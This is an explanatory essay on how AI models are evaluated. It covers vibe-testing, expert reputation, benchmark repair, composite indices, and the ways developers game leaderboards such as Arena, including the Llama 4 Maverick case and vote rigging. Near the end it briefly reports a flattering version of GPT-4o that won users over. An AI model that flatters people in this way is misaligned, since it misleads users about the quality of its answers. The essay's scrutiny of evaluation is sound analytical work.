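It also matters how often testers have the same feeling about updates that turn out fine, but OpenAI does not report this. Suppose one update in 20 is bad, and testers object to 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. An objection then raises the chance that an update is bad from 5% to about 17%. That would justify delaying a launch for more tests, but most objections would still be false alarms.

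Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, when users complained that its programming tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. One introduced a bug that made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for over an hour, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive. The bug had got past code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the tool. Another, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of testing. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

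Here the company's own experienced users missed the faults too, partly because many were using a different version of the tool from the public. The complaints were also hard to distinguish from the usual ones, since users can become harsher even when a model hasn't changed, as Arena's voters did. Anthropic gives the credit to users who sent in specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. Users are probably more reliable when they report a particular fault than when they estimate how much time a model saves them, which people have got badly wrong in controlled trials.

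The other big advantage of vibe-testing is relevance. A benchmark score helps a lawyer only if the benchmark resembles legal work, but a lawyer who tries a model on last month's contracts is testing it on the work itself. In a conversation published by Sana Labs, Mollick said that some of AI's strengths and weaknesses are visible only to people who know their job really well. For example, a developer of medical transcription software told van der Maden and colleagues that one wrong word can negate an entire clinical report.

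A handful of tries is still a small sample, and models give different answers each time. Mollick thinks vibes can be enough for an individual but not for an organisation that will use a model for thousands of tasks. He recommends that organisations write realistic tasks, run each one several times and have experts assess the results.

### Trusting someone else's judgement

Most people don't have time to test every new model, and many couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one in an unfamiliar field. They rely on the judgement of a known evaluator or commentator, or choose a developer whose earlier models worked well. Reputation lets them benefit from other people's testing.

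*Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), is the classic statement of the problem of how a layperson should decide which of two rival experts to believe. *Evaluating expertise*, an online essay, suggests looking at an expert's past accuracy, examining how the expert reaches conclusions, or asking other experts. Past accuracy is the easiest for an outsider to use, provided the expert made clear claims that somebody can check.

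It takes a long record to tell a commentator's skill from luck. Suppose a commentator says which of two new models is better, and later experience settles the question. Someone tossing a coin would get at least seven out of ten such calls right 17% of the time, but at least 21 out of 30 only 2% of the time. Commentators make it possible to check their record when they publish prompts and answers, as Willison does, rather than only reporting that a model feels smart.

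Agreement between commentators is useful if they reached their views independently. If three people are each right 70% of the time, their errors are unrelated and they all prefer the same model, the chance that they are right is about 93%. If two of them are repeating the third, the chance is still 70%. Reviewers can also share a bias without copying one another, for example if they all depend on the same developer for early access.

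Goldman warned against simply counting how many experts are on each side. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that this is often a bad idea but argues that an opinion borrowed from someone else can still add something. If a person is good at choosing which expert to follow, their choice provides some evidence.

Deferring to a source is also more reasonable when being wrong would damage its reputation. After an earlier set of bugs that Anthropic's evaluations had missed, Willison (2025) wrote that the company's reputation for serving its models reliably had taken "a notable hit". He relied on the same kind of pressure when readers asked whether developers were training for his pelican test. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) answered that they would get caught, because he would try other animals on other vehicles. He also quoted Aidan McLaughlin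 of OpenAI, who denied that the company optimised its models for SVG art.

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, later ran a check of this kind for about $80. Seven models drew eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, and another model scored the 1,008 drawings on a five-point scale. The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of the 48 combinations. After adjusting for difficulty, Castillo found no statistically significant sign that any developer's model was unusually good at drawing a pelican on a bicycle. The test could have missed a boost of about half a point. It also could not detect training on SVG drawings in general, which Google does openly and which McLaughlin had denied on OpenAI's behalf.

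Anyone with $80 can repeat Castillo's experiment, but outsiders can't do the same with Anthropic's survey of its own staff about how far a model could speed up AI research, so they have to rely much more on the company's reputation.

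## The case for repairing public benchmarks

Anyone can download a public benchmark, run it on another model and look for mistakes in its answer key. No one can do all of that with votes, secret questions or a reviewer's impressions, so some researchers would rather repair public benchmarks than give up on them.

### Trusting the order but not the score

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems who published a book on benchmarks in 2026, believes that benchmarks are broken but can be repaired, according to the October 2026 Quanta Magazine interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on the institute's website, Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. He calls them "the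 mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise locking test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet, and the field still advanced. Hardt argues that this happened because benchmarks rank models reliably, even though the scores don't carry over from one dataset to another.

Much of his evidence comes from ImageNet. When models were tested on new images for it, they lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy but ranked in nearly the same order. Slightly harder images lower every model's score but don't necessarily change which model does best.

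Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried a much harsher check. They built a dataset the size of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, and made it as different as they could. It shares no classes with ImageNet, and its labels are much noisier because software matched images from the web to classes by their captions alone. They then trained nine well-known image classifier designs from scratch on the new data, with the same tuning budget for each. The nine finished in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. The best model got about 60% right instead of 85%, and the worst about 40% instead of 57%, so the best was about 1.5 times as accurate as the worst on both datasets.

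But those designs span a decade, and 28 points separate the best from the worst on ImageNet. Today's leading language models are often within a point or two of each other, so they are much harder to rank. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against applying their result to benchmarks used to measure capability. A ranking can help a buyer choose between models, but it can't show whether even the best one is good enough for the job.

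### Giving every model the same preparation

The nine image classifiers were all trained on the same pictures. Developers of language models use different and mostly secret training data, so one model may have been trained on far more examples of the kind of task in a test than another. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task". It requires only that the model has seen questions similar to those in the test, whereas contamination means it has seen the test questions themselves. Hardt compares it to a weaker student who beats a stronger one by cramming.

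The remedy is for the evaluator to train every model a little further on the same material before testing it. After this adjustment, old and new models followed the same curve of accuracy against scale, according to the Max Planck Institute's summary of the work. Some of the apparent progress between generations had therefore come from better preparation for the test.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested the effect of giving models extra training before each benchmark, using 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement between two benchmarks using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it, so agreement rose from about 76% of pairs to about 88%. For the two maths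 benchmarks, which ought to agree, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. A large part of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to reflect preparation rather than what each model is good at.

The method has practical limits. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and each benchmark needed at least 1,000 training examples. The evaluator must also be able to train the model, and developers of the leading commercial models rarely let outsiders do that freely.

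The choice of practice material also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on a set of maths problems varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. The model practises on that example first, then on the test questions without the answer key, where it earns a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. With this method, changing the example moved the score by less than 1%.

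To address the concern that practising on the test questions is cheating, Wang and Heckel also let models practise on one half of a test and scored them on the other. The scores on the two halves were almost the same. When they applied the method to a maths model and several versions of it that others had tuned for reasoning, the tuned versions' average lead of 27 points nearly vanished. One version, trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead.

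Equal preparation estimates how good a model could become at a task. That matters to a company that plans to train the model further, but many users need to know how well it performs now. A chatbot subscriber, for example, gets the model as it is, including the effects of any training it has had for the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept this, and recommend ordinary testing for judging a model that is ready to use.

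Hardt's argument also gets weaker when people combine many tests into one ranking. Suppose an index adds up each model's ranks on three tests, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on the first two tests and loses to it on the third, so A leads with a total of 4 (1 + 1 + 2) to B's 5 (2 + 2 + 1). Then two weak models join. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tests but between B and A on the third, which drops A to fourth on that test. A's total rises to 6, B's stays at 5, and B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt traces this instability to a general problem in the theory of voting, and it gets worse as the tests become more varied.

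### Putting different tests on one scale

An index can avoid adding up places if it estimates how hard each test is. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and a_b is its slope. The curve has the same shape as the one that turns a gap between two Arena ratings into a share of votes, but it compares a model with a benchmark instead of with another model. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

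The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

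The following example has two models that took different tests, with one test in common:

| Model | Easy test | Shared test | Hard test | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | – | 60% |
| B | – | 70% | 20% | 45% |

The plain average puts A ahead, but only because A took the easy test. To compare them properly, solve the formula for the gap between capability and difficulty, where p is the score:

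C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

Suppose all three slopes are 0.1 and the shared test has a difficulty of 140. A's score of 30% puts it 8.5 points below that, at 131.5. B's score of 70% puts it 8.5 points above, at 148.5, which is 17 points ahead of A.

The other scores then give the difficulty of the other tests. The easy test is 22 points below A, at about 110, and the hard test is 14 points above B, at about 162. A should therefore get only about 4% on the hard test, and B about 98% on the easy one. If a third model took only the hard test and scored 50%, its capability would be 162, or 31 points above A's, even though the two models never took the same test.

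Epoch also has to estimate the slopes, which takes far more than four scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the first version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current version includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about how far the model's ability is from the test's difficulty.

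The formula, which uses one capability number per model, accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The capability number also tracked METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, more closely than most individual benchmarks did.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations with a moderate amount of noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. A developer such as Anthropic, which has an internal version of the index, would need other evidence before concluding that progress had sped up.

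### What an index inherits from its tests

A bad score affects more than the model that got it. In the example, suppose contamination had raised B's result on the shared test from 60% to 70%. B's true lead over A would be 12.5 points instead of 17, and the hard test would be about four points easier than it seemed. A single bad score does less damage in an index with dozens of benchmarks, but the errors don't cancel out if a developer has tuned its model to many popular ones. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes the gap between open and proprietary models look smaller than it is.

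Some scores come from developers' own reports, which may leave out bad results. Epoch tries to limit this by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It can do less about which subjects the benchmarks cover. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards maths and reasoning, and the fit can't correct for work that no benchmark covers. The fit can also count the same thing twice, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double the weight of its questions.

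A single number also hides specialities. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A model that is excellent in one field and poor elsewhere can get a low ECI.

### Choosing the weights by hand

In Epoch's index, the statistical fit determines how much each benchmark counts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, chooses the weights for its Intelligence Index itself. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and "general"), according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

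These choices can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model X scores 80 in coding and 50 in science, model Y scores 60 and 66, and both score 60 in the other two categories. With equal weights, X leads 62.5 to 61.5. If coding counted for 15% and science for 35%, Y would lead 62.1 to 59.5.

The company also changes its tests often. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the largest weight in its index, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, but version 5.0.1 doesn't include it. In August, it upgraded the AI models that grade some answers, which raised scores slightly. An index value therefore means little without its version number. Frequent changes are hard to avoid, since old tests saturate and good new ones are scarce. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have much clearer methods for raising scores than anyone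 has for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

Still, hand-picked weights have an advantage, because readers can see them and disagree with them. A software company can look up the coding results and ignore the rest. A statistical fit gives more influence to tests that separate models cleanly, and those may not be the tests that matter most to anyone.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a third approach, in which researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia sorted 452 public benchmarks by the kind of work they resemble. They weight each benchmark by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how widely the top ten recent models' scores are spread, what share of recent models have a score, and how new those models are. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of only 0.054, so a specialised compliance test that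 few developers report would hardly count.

Hudson expects the formula to reduce the weight of contaminated benchmarks automatically as their scores bunch together. That should happen if every developer's model has seen the questions, but if only some have, the scores spread out and the benchmark gains weight.

The bank uses public benchmark scores to make a first selection of models and leaves its own checks for later. Before the bank can run an internal test on a model, the supplier has to pass security checks and agree terms for handling data, and repeating that for hundreds of models would take too long.

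### No leaderboard without an audit trail

None of these indices can repair a broken question. In November 2026, Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposed a rule for that problem: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would have to publish the following along with it:

- how people reviewed the benchmark's tasks, and which tasks they removed
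- any requirements that the tests check but the task descriptions leave out
- what the evaluators did to limit and detect leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

Hidden requirements matter especially in programming. A test may reject a correct fix because the model named a function differently from the reference solution, even though the task never specified a name. OpenAI listed this among the faults of SWE-bench Verified, a public test that asks models to fix problems in real programs, when it stopped recommending the benchmark in February 2026, 18 months after introducing it.

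OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after five months. In July it audited the public tasks and found that about 30% were broken. It published this finding but not its verdict on each task, which is the sort of gap Ganhotra wants to close. By then the best score on the public tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 of 731. If about 219 tasks are broken, the model could have solved anywhere from 72% to 100% of the sound ones. Anyone with a list of the broken tasks and the model's result on each task could work out the exact figure.

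Such audits are still needed, even though ImageNot produced the same ranking with noisy labels in Hardt's work. Noise preserves the ranking only if it hurts all models about equally. When a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a model that has seen the reference solution can pass, while an equally good model that hasn't will probably fail.

Checking for leaks is harder for outsiders because it usually requires some knowledge of the training data. Zhang et al., in *Position*, looked at 30 models and found that the developers of only nine had either released the training data or published figures on its overlap with test questions. Without the developers' help, an audit trail will often leave it uncertain whether test questions leaked.

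Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for the previous model. It didn't describe how it had built or checked the test. An audit trail would help readers judge such a score, but they still couldn't run the test themselves.

### What outsiders can do with a public test

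Outsiders can check a test's questions, repeat its results and correct its mistakes only if the test is public. Scale owns SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI was able to have five engineers review each suspicious public task. Nobody outside Scale can do the same with the 276 private tasks unless Scale gives them access. Researchers were also able to build GSM1k, which tests for memorisation, only because they could read the original school maths problems and imitate them.

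Outsiders can also find faults in a benchmark's design. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises how questions were chosen for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The organisers kept only questions that five particular models had all failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any newcomer. Suppose two models can each answer half of all possible questions, and whether one answers a question correctly is independent of whether the other does. If the organisers keep only the questions that the first model fails, it scores 0% and the second scores 50%. Critics could spot this fault because the organisers had disclosed their method.

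Wohnig and colleagues argue that readers can't tell whether a gain on a private benchmark is real or comes from a favourable choice of questions. To address leaks, they propose keeping open benchmarks and adding a supervised exam. Its questions would stay secret until use, and the organisers would replace a fixed share each round and could release the retired ones for others to study. The exam resembles the sealed one that Cruz and Aji proposed, but it would run continuously and use a network of outside reviewers instead of a few committees.

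Publishing a benchmark makes correction possible, but correction can still be slow. Companies had quoted SWE-bench Verified scores in launch announcements and sales presentations for months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark.

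## Can developers game the substitutes?

Gaming a score means raising it without a matching improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. Developers can game a public benchmark by training on its questions. The substitutes make that harder, but each can be gamed in other ways. Researchers have studied the arena most closely because much of its data is public.

### Testing many versions in private

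A developer can put an unreleased model on Arena under a code name, collect votes and learn its rating privately. In April 2025, Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few large companies test many versions this way and publish only the best score. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

The team combined records covering two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. The site's published records leave out private tests, so the team also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes answer wrongly, so the counts are approximate. The team attributed 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Another 16 Meta versions were on the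 separate board for images. The startup Reka had one version, and academic labs had none.

Arena replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. Arena counted nine private tests for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. At least four of Cohere's tests were experiments for the study. Singh and colleagues suspect that smaller developers didn't know they could test several versions at once.

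### What picking the best score adds

Even if all the versions are equally good, picking the highest rating helps. Suppose chance gives each of N ratings an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The average rating is then about right, but the highest is too high by s multiplied by the following factor:

| Versions tested (N) | 2 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess, in multiples of s | 0.56 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

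Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on a model before it reports a rating. After 1,000 votes, the rating's standard error, s, is about 11 points if the opponents' ratings are already well known and the battles are close. The best-scoring of ten equally good versions would then be rated about 17 points too high, on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. On Arena's November board, only 20 points separated the models ranked fourth and fifteenth, so an extra 22 points could move a model up 11 places. With 3,000 votes per version, s falls to about six points, and the best of 27 would be rated about 13 points too high.

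Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. The first gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions' scores and the second about 27, both far more than chance produces after 1,000 votes. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives 14, so Arena's estimate seems roughly right for versions of equal ability.

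The excess also shrinks after release, because the model's earlier luck doesn't affect new votes. If a model has 1,000 private votes and then gets 2,000 new ones, a third of the excess remains in the combined rating, so 22 points become about seven. But a developer announces its rating at launch, when the excess is largest.

According to The Decoder, an online AI magazine, Arena's operators called the assumption that all versions of a model are equal unrealistic, since versions often differ in ability. If true strength varies between versions with standard deviation t, the best measured version beats the average by the same factor times √(s² + t²), and a share t²/(s² + t²) of that lead is real. With 27 versions, s at 11 points and t at 15 points, the winner would lead the average by about 37 points, about 24 of them real.

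Cohere submitted the same model to the live site twice, and four other models ranked between the two copies. It also submitted two different release candidates for another model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two candidates.

Picking the best version of a model is partly good product testing, as Arena argues. It becomes gaming when the developer doesn't publish the losing scores, because readers then can't tell how much of the winning score is luck. It can also mislead when the winning version is better only at attracting votes.

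### Training on what voters ask

A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt that Arena users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, while Reka's highest rate was 3.3%.

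Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of its battles and accused the researchers of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. But the study's two figures for open models total 38.6%, so the two sides largely agree on the numbers. Arena attributed the unequal exposure to its policy of favouring the best models.

Testing more versions brings in more prompts. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one version on the site and 19.4% with three. Old prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

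To estimate how much arena data helps, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, drawing 0%, 30% and 70% of their training examples from the arena. An AI judge then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the arena. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively.

The study's headline gain of "up to 112%" comes from this result. It is a relative gain, as the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, or about 26 percentage points. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show a gain of that size on the arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with the arena's. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on prompts much like the test's.

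The extra training didn't improve the model's general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The researchers take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model learned patterns specific to one test rather than a broader skill. But a model could become much better at answering ordinary requests without improving on a multiple-choice exam. A better check would have been a set of real requests from people who had never used the arena. The experiment does show that arena data helps developers do well on arena-like prompts, and some developers get far more of it than others.

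The study also criticised how the site retires models. Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, but the official list of retired models had only 47. The share was 88% to 89% for open models and 80% for proprietary ones. Because the prompts change over time, a model that leaves early keeps a rating based on old tasks, and its old results still affect the ratings of its former opponents. In a simulation of four models with different strengths on two kinds of task, retiring one halfway through changed the final order.

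### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena did neither. Under its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer can still test multiple private versions and withdraw a version before its rating settles, and Arena sends the results only to that developer. Arena also gives developers the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models.

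Other changes reduce the problem. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025. In September 2025, it began marking the score of any model that had been tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes came in. It had originally promised to do this only when more than ten versions were tested in parallel. Readers can see from the label that a score may partly reflect luck, but not how many versions the developer tried.

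Arena has also tightened its rules on what a developer may submit. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let a developer choose a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) when Arena tested a public model. The October policy omits that permission. Both versions require a developer that publishes a score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. This rule addresses what Meta did in April 2025.

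### The model that came second and the one people got

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised a score of 1,417 on Arena's leaderboard, which put the model in second place. The announcement, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". Meta had released a different version for download, and that one came 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder.

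Meta told The Verge that it was experimenting with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site didn't explicitly forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers weren't told that the score didn't apply to the model they could download. Arena's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They also released more than 2,000 of the battles to show what voters had preferred.

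Style control, the adjustment for length and formatting, moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. If the released version's rank is a fair guide to what Maverick could do without the chat tuning, style control corrected for only a small part of the effect. Tone, humour and enthusiasm can also win votes, and the adjustment at the time didn't cover them. Some of the gap between the two versions may also have been a real improvement in conversation. Arena's operators consider it good for developers to optimise for what users prefer, and a company choosing a chatbot might agree, but one choosing a model to write software would have learned little from the score.

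Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later admitted that "results were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's report on an interview with LeCun. Outsiders caught the arena discrepancy quickly because Meta had released the model's weights (the numbers that define it), so anyone could run the model and compare. With a closed model, they would have to work out from its answers whether the public version was the one voters had seen.

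### Rigged votes

The arena is also vulnerable to dishonest voting. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated rigging with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's rank. In one example, Microsoft's Phi-3-small rose 15 places with rigging, but only one place after about 27,000 ordinary new votes.

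*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study carried out with the arena's developers, estimates that an attacker could manipulate the rankings with roughly a thousand votes. In its simulation, it took 696 votes to lift a Google model from second place to first, and 3,127 to lift Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first. An attacker can't choose which models appear, so the attacker also had to go through many battles without voting. Including those, the totals were about 45,000 and 206,000 battles.

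Both simulations assume that the arena fails to catch the attacker. When the second study came out, the arena already limited how often people could vote and looked for bots and malicious users, and it was adding logins and further checks. In September 2025, it also began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Its operators said in early 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking, which is mildly reassuring, although a careful attacker would try to look like an ordinary voter.

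Betting gives outsiders a motive to rig votes as well. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, has offered contracts on which company will have the top AI model at the end of a month, and settled them using the arena's leaderboard. The contracts pay according to rank, so a one-point shift between two nearly tied models could decide who wins the money, even though it would hardly matter to a user. An employee who knew how an unreleased model was doing in private tests could profit without rigging anything. The motive alone isn't evidence that anyone has rigged votes for money.

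### Ranks that depend on a few votes

A ranking can be fragile even if everyone votes honestly. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the model in first place. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential ones and recalculates all the ratings. They also tried it on basketball results:

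| Data | Total votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena prompts, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

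In the first row, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. The second-place version would have ranked first without two of its losses, which were to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers searched for the two most damaging votes. Removing two at random would almost never change the order. Any ranking is easy to flip when the top two are nearly tied, and removing a tiny share of games changes the basketball ranking too. MT-bench was much more stable, and Huang and colleagues think this is probably because it used expert judges and carefully written questions. But it also had only six models, so larger gaps between them could explain some of the difference.

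Fragile ranks make gaming easier, since a developer near the top needs only a tiny advantage to claim first place. Arena now reports a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the best and worst positions the confidence intervals allow. A one-point lead would help a developer much less if readers and journalists used the spread, but headlines about a new number one still use the single rank.

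### How secret questions leak

A developer can learn from repeated scoring on a private holdout, although it has no voters to recruit or charm. If a contest shows entrants their exact score for each list of answers they submit, an entrant who changes one answer and sees the score rise knows that the new answer is right. By repeating this, the entrant could work out the whole answer key without reading a question.

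Developers usually submit a model for scoring, so they learn more slowly which changes help. They can still keep only the changes that raise the score, and some of those will have raised it by luck. On a test with 120 questions, the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If a developer tested ten equally good versions with independent errors, the highest score would be about seven points too high on average. With 1,200 questions, the excess would be about two points. Versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions, so the real excess would be smaller in both cases.

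Evaluators can limit gaming by allowing fewer attempts, rounding the scores they report, or, as the ARC Prize contest does, keeping a second set of questions for the final result. An entry that does well on the first set by luck loses that advantage on the second. A public leaderboard that tests every new model on the same questions doesn't have this check.

The other, more direct leak is that a developer can store the questions that reach its servers during a test. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Cohere analysed 197,217 conversations that Arena had sent to its models over six months. Arena's rules allowed this, and Cohere used the data to study the arena. But a developer could keep and examine the questions from a secret test in the same way, unless a contract forbids it and the developer complies.

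Stored questions come without the answer key, but the developer's staff or a stronger model can often work out the answers. Those answers might help the developer's next model, though they can't change the score of the one that has just taken the test. The first score on a new set of questions is therefore the most trustworthy.

The stored questions also show which subjects come up, how long the tasks are and what format the answers need, which helps a developer write similar exercises for training. A check for copied questions in the training data would not detect these exercises. The evaluator would need fresh questions in a different style to notice their effect on scores.

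### Tuning for first impressions

Testing a model on private prompts prevents that kind of preparation, but the tester can still be swayed by the model's style. The blog Birchtree compared Maverick's success with cola taste tests, in which people who get a single sip tend to prefer the sweeter drink. A vote after one or two answers is a similar test. A developer can make its model friendlier, more confident and more neatly formatted, and these qualities show up whatever the prompt is about.

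Improvised prompts protect against training on particular questions but do little against tuning a model to people's general tastes. Early users seemed to like a flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained on users' ratings. OpenAI doesn't appear to have intended this training as gaming, but a developer that wanted to impress reviewers could do the same on purpose.

Vibe-testers can guard against a model's charm by giving it tasks whose results they can check. A programmer can run the code, and a lawyer can see whether the model found a clause the lawyer already knew was in the contract. Using a model for several weeks also helps, because flattery and padding become annoying. But few people wait that long before sharing an opinion, and reviews get the most attention in the first hours after a launch.

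A developer can exploit the good reputation it already has, even though it can't train a model to have one. People believed Meta's score partly because they expected a large company not to submit a special version of its model. Fear of losing that trust discourages gaming only when outsiders have a reasonable chance of finding out. Training for one famous prompt, such as Willison's pelican, is fairly easy to expose. It would be much harder to show that a developer had tuned its model to make a good impression in the first ten minutes of use.

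### Gaming many tests together

A composite index is harder to game than a single test because a trick that works on one test has little effect on the total. If an index is the plain average of 20 tests, a developer that gains 20 points on one test by memorising its answers raises the index by only one point. Luck also matters less. Suppose the errors on the tests are independent and have the same standard deviation, s. The top scorer among 27 equally good versions of a model would then be expected to exceed its true score by 2.0s on a single test, but by only 2.0s/√20, or about 0.45s, on the index.

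*Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th on Epoch AI's index, out of the 101 models tracked at its release, well below the experimental version's second place on the arena. Tuning for chat doesn't help much with maths problems and picture puzzles. But the comparison slightly overstates how well the index resists gaming, because Epoch AI introduced it only after Maverick came out, so Meta couldn't have tuned the model for it.

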